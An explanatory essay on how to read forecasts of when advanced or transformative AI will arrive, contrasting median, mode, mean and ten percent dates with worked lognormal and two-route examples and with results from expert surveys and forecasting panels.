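# Median and lower-tail dates in disagreements over when transformative AI will arrive

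## What does a forecast date for advanced AI mean?

For decades, researchers, executives and professional forecasters have published estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Names for the event include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people across most cognitive work, and transformative AI, which is AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Writers on the subject call such an estimate a "timeline" and mostly state it as a single year or a number of years from now.

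A forecast date is a single point in a probability distribution over possible arrival years, so it leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Someone who says 2030 and someone who says 2050 may put nearly the same odds on arrival in the next few years. To judge how far they disagree, a reader needs to know which point in the distribution each date marks and what event each person has in mind.

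### Points on a probability curve

A timeline distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster assigns to transformative AI arriving in each future year or never. For example, a hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2026 might give 2% to each year from 2027 to 2031, 4% to 2032, 2% to each year from 2033 to 2050, and 1% to each year from 2051 to 2090. The remaining 10% is her probability that it never arrives.

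Adding up her probabilities year by year gives a cumulative curve, which shows the probability of arrival by the end of each year. Her curve reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2050 and 90% in 2090, then stays flat. A quantile is the year when the curve reaches a chosen probability. Her ten percent date (the 10% quantile) is 2031, and her median date, the year by which she thinks arrival is 50% likely, is 2050. Her 80% interval runs from her 10% date to her 90% date, here 2031 to 2090. The early tail is the years well before the median, when arrival is possible but less likely than not.

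Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2032, eighteen years before her median. The two dates are consistent because 2032 has only a 4% chance, even though that is higher than the chance for any other year.

The mean is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability. She doesn't have one because she puts 10% on never. Koby Lewis (2026) points out in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* that any nonzero probability of never makes the expected arrival date infinite or undefined, depending on how "never" is represented mathematically. If never is infinitely far in the future, the mean is infinite, since a tenth of infinity is still infinity. If never has no date, the mean can't be calculated. Using a remote year instead doesn't help, because the mean then depends on the year chosen. If she enters never as the year 3000, her mean is 2147, but if she enters it as the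 year 12000, her mean is 3047. Few forecasters can honestly give never a probability of zero, since some other catastrophe might come first, or governments might enforce an indefinite ban.

She can calculate a conditional mean, the average arrival date over only those cases where transformative AI does arrive, which is about 2053. That average is valid, but it leaves out her doubt about whether transformative AI will arrive at all.

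The median is much less sensitive to late cases. It is the date by which the forecaster's cumulative probability of arrival reaches 50%, so it stays the same whether the late cases fall in 2090, in 2900 or not at all. A forecaster who puts the probability that transformative AI never arrives above 50% has no median date, but still has a ten percent date unless that probability is above 90%.

Lewis guesses that most people who quote a timeline mean the median, because the best-known sources that define their figure tend to use it: the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the research group Epoch AI, and a large recurring survey of AI researchers. One reader replied that they usually think in modes, which give earlier dates. Even careful work can label a figure inconsistently. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the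 2020 Metaculus figure of 50 years as a mean in a graph caption and as a median in the running text.

Some surveys ask separately whether AGI will arrive at all, so their headline median date assumes that it does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel of experts for the chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and then, supposing that happens, for the year. The median answers were 80% and 2050, which together imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, which puts the overall median somewhere in the 2050s or early 2060s. This estimate is rough, because medians of separate answers don't strictly multiply, but the gap between the conditional and overall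 medians is several years and comes entirely from how the survey treats the possibility that AGI never arrives.

### One forecaster's distribution, read closely

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his full probability distribution over arrival dates, so his forecast is unusually easy to check. He forecasts when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, calls this top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. The philosopher Toby Ord works through Kokotajlo's chart from early 2026 in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought.

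The chart peaks in 2028, which is Kokotajlo's mode, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval runs from 2027, by which he gives a 10% chance of arrival, to some point after 2050, by which he gives a 90% chance. He could truthfully offer any of these four dates when asked for one, because they all come from the same forecast, even though the earliest and latest are more than two decades apart.

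Most of that distance comes after his median, which is about three years later than his 10% date and at least twenty years earlier than his 90% date. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast for a lower threshold, the full automation of coding, is skewed in the same way. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives Lifland's 10%, 50% and 90% dates as mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085. One would expect this skew for any event that cannot happen in the past and has no deadline in the future.

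Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. It gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to everything later, so even the most likely term has only slightly more than a one in three chance. Ord thinks a policy maker who really understood the chart would summarize it by saying that they have no idea when this will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. He concedes that this understates the information in the distribution, but prefers it to "4 years", which nearly everyone would take to mean three to five.

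These figures also give a rough lower bound on the mean. If arrival is certain eventually, and each slice of probability sits at the earliest date it could occupy, the mean is in late 2031, which is still after the median. The actual mean depends heavily on the last tenth of the probability, which lies beyond 2050, where there is little evidence. Moving that tenth forty years later would move the mean four years later but leave the mode, the median and the 10% and 90% dates unchanged.

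When Kokotajlo described his views in words at the end of December 2025, he put 6% on there being no AGI even in 2050. That implies a 90% date before 2050, whereas Ord puts it after 2050. The difference might arise because the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" loosely, for a set of milestones that includes some easier than TED-AI, or because a long thin tail is hard to read off a chart.

Two other kinds of number can be mistaken for a median. One is a rounded year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's January 2026 median at December 2030, so "2030" here means almost 2031. When the group has only a year on record, it assumes the middle of that year. The other is the output of a forecasting model with every input set to its median. This output sometimes differs significantly from the median of the model's forecasts because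 many uncertain inputs combine in complicated ways, and the group lists the two separately.

Kokotajlo's early-2026 chart is a worked example and no longer shows his current view. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by April 2026 both men's TED-AI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier. In August the group reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

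### Matching the event

Two dates are comparable only if they are dates for the same thing. "Arrival" in what follows means the moment when an AI system meets a stated threshold, and the thresholds in circulation vary a good deal. The survey of researchers that Lewis cites, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Other forecasters set the bar elsewhere:

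| Threshold | Source | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | An AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | AI can do all AI research and development, making human researchers obsolete |
| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
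| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Transformative AI | Forethought (Ord) | AI could take over the world if its goals were bad, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |

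HLMI includes physical work and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI does not, so two forecasters who disagree about robotics could agree on when AGI will arrive but give very different dates for HLMI. Metaculus's definition of AGI also includes robotics, which 80,000 Hours says makes it too strict. 80,000 Hours also says the definition is too loose because it doesn't test for long independent projects or new scientific insight.

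A forecast date can depend more on the threshold chosen than on the forecaster. In January 2026, Lifland's median was in 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI, about three years later. In the survey of researchers, the 50% date was 2047 for machines doing every *task* and 2116 for machines being able to do every *occupation*. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ, and suggest that the wording and order of the questions may be responsible.

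Forecasts must also assume the same conditions to be comparable. Respondents to the HLMI question are asked to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. These instructions exclude some of the ways in which "never" could come true. The AI Futures Project found that its own members had been answering different questions. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group acknowledges that it had been unclear whether its forecasts allowed for events such as a government slowdown, and that some members had explicitly assumed there would be none. Its forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast will tend to give an earlier date than the same person's forecast of what will actually happen.

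Even a written threshold may not produce a clear date. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from below, but once they are in the mist they cannot say at which step they entered it. He notes that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 already argued that the best current systems count as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this vagueness by counting AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists. This gives a definite answer, but it means forecasting a change of opinion, which could come some time after the technology.

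### The two camps

People usually discuss these dates as a contest between "short timelines" and "long timelines". The labels loosely refer to people with early or late median dates. Ord's example of the short camp is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later, Amodei described the result of such AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said it would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. Ord's example of the long camp is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

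Even this standard pairing compares different measures. "Most likely in 2026 or 2027" reads like a mode, 2045 is a median, and the two men are describing different achievements. They surely disagree, but subtracting one date from the other does not show by how much.

The meaning of a "long" timeline has also changed. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in an essay that long timelines "have gotten crazy short". Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. Their opponents replied that there was no evidence of it coming in the next 30. By 2025 many of those opponents were saying 10 to 20 years, roughly the same range that people with short timelines had given earlier.

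Individual forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, though the 2070 figure was reconstructed later from a 30% chance he gave for 2040. It is less certain how far the shift extends beyond people who follow AI closely. One reader of Toner's essay objected that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea of AI replacing them soon.

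To show how bold early dates once seemed, Toner cites a 2016 post with an 8,500-word defense of a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. That claim concerned only the early tail, so a reader in 2016 could have accepted it and still held a median date late in the century.

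## How can medians decades apart go with the same ten percent date?

The wider a forecaster's probability distribution, the further the ten percent date falls before the median. Someone with a late median can therefore have an early ten percent date if her probabilities are spread widely around that median. Someone else with a much earlier median may have a ten percent date no sooner than hers, because he puts nearly all his probability in a few years and little in the first one or two.

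### A narrow forecast and a wide one

The lognormal distribution is a convenient way to put numbers on this. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be shorter than the median by a given factor as it is to be longer by that factor. If the median wait is 20 years, arrival in under 10 years is exactly as likely as arrival after more than 40. The late side has a long tail, as in the real forecasts above. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and often argues with them about dates, wrote in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that AGI timelines are "very lognormal".

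The width depends on a single number, σ (sigma), which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time. A tenth of any bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its middle, and another tenth lies more than 1.28 above it, so:

10% waiting time = median × exp(−1.28σ)

90% waiting time = median × exp(+1.28σ)

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Multiplying the two lines cancels the exponentials, so the 10% and 90% waiting times always multiply to the square of the median waiting time. Anyone who assumes a lognormal distribution and names a median and a 10% date has therefore committed to a 90% date.

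Two invented forecasters at the end of 2026 have the same threshold in mind. Forecaster A has a median wait of 6 years and a σ of 0.54. Since exp(−1.28 × 0.54) is one half, A's 10% waiting time is half the median, or 3 years, and the 90% waiting time is double the median, or 12 years. Forecaster B has a median wait of 20 years and a σ of 1.48. With this larger σ, B's 10% waiting time is 15% of the median, which is also 3 years, and the 90% waiting time is 133 years. Their median dates are 2032 and 2046, but both have a ten percent date of 2029.

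| Chance of arrival within | Forecaster A (median 6 years) | Forecaster B (median 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05% | 2% |
| 2 years | 2% | 6% |
| 3 years | 10% | 10% |
| 5 years | 37% | 17% |
| 10 years | 83% | 32% |
| 20 years | 99% | 50% |

Before year 3, B gives the higher probability. B thinks arrival within two years is three times as likely as A does, although someone who had heard only their medians would say B has the longer timelines. After year 3 the order reverses, and by year 5 A's probability is more than double B's. Two lognormal curves with different widths cross exactly once, so A and B agree only at 10%, and their 20% dates are already two years apart.

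B's most likely moment of arrival also comes before A's. The mode of a lognormal is the median × exp(−σ²), which is 4.5 years for A and 2.2 years for B. B peaks at only about 4% a year, compared with 14% for A, and under B the chance of arrival by its peak is only 7%.

Toby Ord suggests in his Forethought essay that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. One side says the world could change within a few years, while the other says 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few. Both statements fit B's forecast, which gives 10% to the next three years and 18% to the period between year 10 and year 20.

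To have such an early ten percent date, B must also give a 10% chance that transformative AI still won't have arrived by 2159. That isn't eccentric, since Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. But if the ten percent date stays fixed, the ninety percent date moves back quickly as the median gets later. A forecaster with a median of 40 years and a 10% waiting time of 3 would need a σ of about 2 and a 90% waiting time of more than 500 years. For medians that far apart, a single lognormal curve starts to look like an implausible description of what anyone believes.

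### One large step or several small ones

A forecaster may have good reasons, besides feeling less sure, to give a wider forecast than someone else. The number of steps they think remain makes a large difference.

Suppose B thinks that only one breakthrough is missing, with a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. B's median is then 20 years away and B's 10% date is 3 years away. Suppose A thinks that five engineering tasks remain, which people must finish one after another, and that each takes an unpredictable time averaging about 15 months. A's median is then 6 years away and A's 10% date is 3.1 years away. B puts some probability on the first year because the breakthrough could come then, while A puts almost none on it because all five tasks would have to go unusually well.

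*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of AI systems that improve themselves. When progress consists of many small ideas, arrival times cluster tightly around one date, which is 16.65 months away in the paper's worked illustration. When progress consists of a few large ideas, the distribution is wide and right-skewed, with a 14–20% chance of arrival within 12 months at the same average pace. These figures illustrate the paper's theorems and are not forecasts. The distribution widens however the model is calibrated, but the extra early probability depends on the calibration.

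After ten years without arrival, these two forecasts would be further apart. B would still give a 3.4% chance of arrival in the coming year and a median 20 years away, because its yearly chance is constant. A would give more than a one in three chance for the coming year and a median only about a year and a half away, because it implies that most of the engineering would be finished by then.

### Disagreement about whether current methods suffice

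Medians can also differ when people agree about how long each possible path would take but disagree about which path the world is on.

The computing power used to train the leading AI systems has grown more than fourfold a year. Patel's essay argues that this can't continue past 2030, because chips, electricity and even the share of the economy spent on training would reach their limits. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and "the yearly probability of AGI craters". He sums this up as "this decade or bust", but clarifies that he means a lower chance per year. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, argues similarly that investment and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI gets good enough by about then to sustain its own progress, or progress slows.

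In a simple example, transformative AI can arrive by one of two routes. On the fast route, current methods need only more scale and engineering, and arrival takes between 1 and 5 years. On the slow route, current methods lack something important, and arrival takes between 10 and 50 years. Within each range, arrival is equally likely at any time. The forecasters agree on all of this and differ only in how likely they think the fast route is.

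A forecaster who gives the fast route 60% adds 15 percentage points of probability a year from year 1 onward, reaching 10% at year 1.7 and 50% at year 4.3. A forecaster who gives it 20% adds 5 points a year, reaching 10% at year 3 and 20% at year 5, when the fast route stops adding probability. The total stays at 20% until year 10, when the slow route starts adding 2 points a year. The 30 points still needed to reach 50% take 15 years, so the median falls at year 25.

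| Weight on the fast route | 10% waiting time | Median wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 years | 4.3 years | 60% |
| 40% | 2.0 years | 16.7 years | 40% |
| 20% | 3.0 years | 25 years | 20% |
| 5% | 12.1 years | 28.9 years | 5% |

The medians of the 60% and 20% forecasters are two decades apart, but their ten percent dates differ by only 16 months. Everyone who gives the fast route at least a 20% chance, including those who are certain of it, reaches 10% between 1.4 and 3 years from now. Nobody in this example has to think that arrival could take centuries, as the lognormal forecaster with a 40-year median did. The 60% forecaster still thinks arrival within five years is three times as likely as the 20% forecaster does, a difference that doesn't show up in their ten percent dates.

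The median is unstable when the weight is near one half. Moving the weight from 51% to 49% moves the median from 4.9 years to 10.8, because no probability lies in between, while the ten percent date shifts by about two weeks. Something similar seems to happen to the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, who says in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, that his median depends on whom he has talked to most recently. It is decades away after he talks with Benson-Tilsen, who thinks that AI still lacks essential ideas, and a single-digit number of years away after he talks with Daniel Kokotajlo. Demski doesn't give his ten percent date after each conversation, but if he is shifting weight between two pictures without abandoning either, that date should have moved far less than his median.

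The ten percent date also has an unstable point, where the fast route's weight falls through 10%. Below that weight, the fast route can't supply the first tenth of the probability alone, so the forecaster doesn't reach 10% until the slow route makes up the difference. At a weight of 5%, the ten percent date is 12 years away. A forecaster at 20% reaches it nine years earlier, even though most people would put the two in the same camp because their medians are 25 years for the one at 20% and 29 for the one at 5%. The distance between two medians therefore doesn't show whether the forecasters agree about the early tail.

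Some of that sharpness comes from the artificial gap between year 5 and year 10. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one reason to expect a more gradual transition. Larger computing projects take longer to go from plan to product, and its best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Current trends would put a trillion-dollar cluster at around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. If the slow route began at year 5 instead of year 10, the forecaster with 5% on the fast route would reach 10% at about 7 years, which is still more than twice as long as the forecaster with 20% would take.

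A single disputed assumption can lead people to different forecasts. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* estimates how large the chip maker NVIDIA's revenue would have to be before AI could automate remote work, then extends the revenue trend to that level. If revenue keeps growing by a constant percentage, the wait is 7 to 8 years. If it grows by a constant amount, as it roughly had since early 2023, the wait is on the order of centuries. The essay rejects the shorter wait because such growth usually slows, and the longer one because it considers it clearly too pessimistic. For someone unsure which trend to expect, the median would mean very little, and the ten percent date would come almost entirely from the faster trend.

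### When agreement is impossible

Two lognormal forecasters with the same σ and different medians can't share a ten percent date. Each forecaster's ten percent waiting time is the median multiplied by exp(−1.28σ), so when σ is the same, the waiting times have the same ratio as the medians. If A and B, with medians of 6 and 20 years, both had a σ of 0.54, their ten percent waiting times would be 3 and 10 years. If both had a σ of 1.48, the waiting times would be 0.9 and 3 years. For the dates to coincide, the forecaster with the later median must have a σ larger by 0.78 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the medians. For medians of 6 and 20 years, that difference is 0.94, which is the gap between A's σ of 0.54 and B's of 1.48.

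If both camps believed that arrival had the same probability every year until it happened, but disagreed about that probability, they also couldn't agree on the 10% date. The median wait would be 6.6 times the wait to 10% (log 0.5 divided by log 0.9) whatever the yearly probability, so they would disagree about the early dates by the same factor as about the late ones. B's figures happen to fit this pattern almost exactly, but A's don't come close. With a constant yearly chance, a median of 6 years would put the 10% date 11 months away.

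Uncertainty about the size of the yearly chance doesn't by itself explain how medians decades apart can go with the same ten percent date. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) builds a forecast on a yearly chance of success that is constant but unknown. The forecaster picks a probability of success for the first year of AI research, which Davidson mostly dates to 1956, and lowers the estimate after each year of failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives a simple example in which someone who starts at 1 in 100 and sees a hundred failures ends up at 1 in 200.

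In the version that Davidson favors, the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after k more years is M/(M + k), where M is roughly one divided by the current yearly chance. This falls to 90% when k is M/9 and to 50% when k is M, so the median wait is always nine times the 10% wait. Counted from the end of 2020, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives a 10% wait of about 18 years and a median wait of about 163, while a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives about 40 and 363. These waits are much longer than most people would now give because, by design, the method leaves out how capable AI systems have become. Since the ratio is fixed, two people who use this version and disagree only about how hard AGI looked in 1956 will have different ten percent dates as well as different medians.

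All these failures have the same cause. If one distribution is another stretched along the time axis, every date moves by the same factor, including the ten percent date. Ord remarks that the 2023 forecasts of three well-known forecasters have the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently". Taken literally, that would mean they disagree about the early tail in proportion to their medians. He also points out how much the three forecasts overlap, but forecasts can overlap without sharing a ten percent date.

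### What a median alone implies

One informal argument uses the median to estimate the early tail directly. Its premise is that even a cautious person should put the median no more than 10 to 20 years away. Half of the probability would then fall within that period, so the next three years should get about 10%.

The arithmetic holds if the forecaster spreads the first half of the probability evenly over the years before the median. With a median of 10 years, that is 5 percentage points a year, or 15% within three years. With a median of 15 years, it is exactly 10% within three years. With a median of 20 years, it is 2.5 points a year, or 7.5% within three years. People who make this argument tend to add a little probability to the near term because they think computing power is growing unusually fast now and must slow later. That brings the 20-year case up to 10% as well.

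But the even spread is an assumption about shape that needs its own argument, because the median doesn't support it. With a median of 15 years and A's σ of 0.54, the chance of arrival within three years is about 1 in 700. With B's σ of 1.48, it is about 1 in 7. Spreading the first half evenly gives the same ten percent date as a σ of about 1.26, closer to B's than to A's. The assumption isn't extreme, since a constant yearly chance of arrival would put 13% in the first three years rather than 10%.

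One popular argument for an early ten percent date is that nobody knows when AGI will come, so one should spread the probability widely, which puts some of it on early dates. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) objects that the same reasoning would give a 10% chance within a decade to advanced nanotechnology, to a major nuclear catastrophe and to the collapse of the global financial system. With enough items on the list, some upheaval in the next ten years becomes nearly certain, which doesn't fit the historical record. The essay's own estimate for AGI within ten years was 1–2%, partly because its author saw no breakthroughs comparable to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system of 2016. That evidence is long out of date, but the objection to deriving a probability from one's own ignorance is still a good one. The case for early probability therefore has to come from facts about AI, such as the rapid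 growth in computing power on which Patel and 80,000 Hours rely.

Benson-Tilsen puts less probability on the early years than the even-spread assumption implies. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he puts his median at around 2075 and gives 3–10% to the first 10 to 15 years. An even spread up to a median about fifty years away would have given 10–15%. He gives the following decades more probability per year because he thinks that the field lacks some of the ideas it needs, and that people must find many of them in sequence. He says that if he built a proper model, he might start from a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe the total time for several random steps in a row, like A's five pieces of engineering. He calls his figures "butt-numbers" and has little faith in their exact values.

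Davidson compared a model in which AGI takes one step with a model in which it takes ten steps in a row, holding fixed the chance of success within the first century of research. Requiring ten steps shifted probability from the early years to later ones, and the yearly chance overtook that of the one-step model only after about 50 years of effort. After those 50 years, however, the two models' chances for the next few years were within a factor of about two of each other. The ten-step model doesn't specify how many steps are already complete, so only one may remain. Believing that AGI needs many steps is therefore a weak reason to lower the probability for the next few years, unless one also believes that several of those steps still lie ahead. Benson-Tilsen does believe this, though he adds that he doesn't know how many insights are missing and that they could be only a couple of decades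 away.

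## What ten percent and fifty percent dates do surveys report?

Several surveys have asked AI researchers for both an early date and a median, and the two dates tend to be decades apart. In the largest such survey up to 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A group's combined forecast can have an early 10% date even if most of its members' forecasts don't, and a change in the question's wording can move the dates by decades.

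### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, which was everyone it could find contact details for. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only two venues and had 352 and 738 respondents.

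AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes several precautions against a skewed sample. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Respondents answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, so few can have quit because they disliked the subject. One known skew makes the dates slightly too late, because people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and Grace and colleagues found that those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Even a representative sample of AI researchers may still forecast poorly, since forecasting takes a different skill from building AI, and AI Impacts recommends treating their dates as rough estimates.

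In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. Half of them gave the number of years until they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that machines would get there within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves to get a pooled forecast. The first three rounds gave these dates for HLMI:

| Round | Pooled 10% year | Pooled 50% year |
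|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047, while the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. Because the surveys were seven years apart, the 10% date was still closer in 2023, at four years away compared with nine in 2016. The wait until the 50% date fell from 45 years to 24. Both waits roughly halved, so the early tail moved about as much as the median in proportion. If the 10% wait had stayed at nine years, the 10% date in the 2023 survey would have been 2032.

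The median moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers.

The 2023 dates are now out of date too. AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle ending "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the round's median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open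 problems.

### Other surveys and panels

Older surveys used different thresholds. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than HLMI. The median answers were 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, though the paper's summary gives the 50% date as 2040 to 2050. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Their pooled 50% year was 2060, close to the 2016 and 2022 results for HLMI.

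The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions. Participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts' median was 9% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The experts' ten percent date was therefore just after 2030, and the superforecasters' was probably a good deal later. The two groups still disagreed about the early tail after months in which the organizers had encouraged them to persuade each other.

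The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized that tournament, now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In the panel's latest survey on AGI timing, held from April 20 to May 11, 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, and their median date was 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047, so they now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do.

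The institute published no ten percent date, but a rough one follows from the other figures. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives at all, the overall chance reaches 10% when the chance conditional on arrival reaches 12.5%. That happens in about 2034 if the experts' curve is lognormal up to its median, or in late 2032 if they spread the first 25% of their probability evenly over the years to 2039.

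These 2026 experts therefore have a later ten percent date than the 2023 survey respondents, even though they answered three years later and were considering an easier threshold that excludes physical work. Some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between different groups of people. The two organizations also combine answers differently. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's answer, while AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities.

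### Pooled dates and typical dates

Suppose four people in a group of five think there is no chance of HLMI by 2030, and the fifth thinks there is a 50% chance. Their estimates average 10%, so 2030 is the group's pooled ten percent date, even though four of them put their own ten percent date later and the fifth puts it earlier.

Something similar happened in the 2023 survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers alongside his reanalysis. They make it possible to compare the pooled dates with the answers of the median respondent, counting forward from 2023. "Occupations" in this table is the survey's question on full automation of labour, which asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people:

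| | Pooled forecast | Median respondent, asked for years | Median respondent, asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), 10% | 2027 | 2028 | 2033 |
| All tasks (HLMI), 50% | 2047 | 2043 | 2063 |
| All occupations, 10% | 2037 | 2063 | 2073 |
| All occupations, 50% | 2116 | 2093 | after 2073 |

The pooled ten percent date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is one to six years earlier than the typical respondent's, but for the automation of all occupations it is 26 to 36 years earlier. Asked for the probability that machines could do every occupation within 20 years, respondents gave an average of 12% but a median of only 2%. About one in seven gave 30% or more, which raised the average. The claim that "AI researchers see a 10% chance of full automation by 2037" therefore describes the average forecast but greatly overstates the probability that the typical researcher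 gives.

Averaging forecasts can give earlier or later dates than taking their median. Adamczewski compared the two methods on six milestones. Each time, the average gave higher probabilities in the early years, because a few people expect the milestone soon, and lower probabilities in the late years, because a few people think it will take centuries or never happen. An average of many narrow forecasts can therefore be very wide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. That split covers all the panel's questions, not only dates for AGI, but if it roughly holds for AGI too, a wide pooled curve is poor evidence that individual experts have wide curves.

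In the 2023 survey, 2047 is the year when the average of the researchers' probabilities of HLMI reaches 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes this result as "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability of HLMI by 2047", which a reader would naturally misread as the view of the median researcher.

The pooled date is still useful. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right probabilities should adopt the average. In the group of five, she should take the 10% seriously, but she can't call it a consensus, because four of the five would tell her not to worry.

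She might also think the average gives too little weight to confident doubters. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, while forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%. The doubter in the second pair thinks the event is ten times less likely, but the average barely changes. A common alternative is to convert each probability to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and take the geometric mean. This gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

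Adamczewski couldn't apply this method directly to the survey because many people had answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers. When he replaced the most extreme answers with milder ones, the results came close to the ordinary average only if he raised everything below about 10% to 10% and lowered everything above about 90% to 90%. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal for a ten percent date, which depends on how much weight to give people who think the chance is far below 10%.

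### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts randomly asks each respondent one of two kinds of question, such as "In what year will the chance reach 10%?" or "What is the chance within ten years?" Both kinds of answer describe the same probability curve, so a person with a settled forecast should give matching answers. But respondents asked for probabilities consistently give answers that imply later dates.

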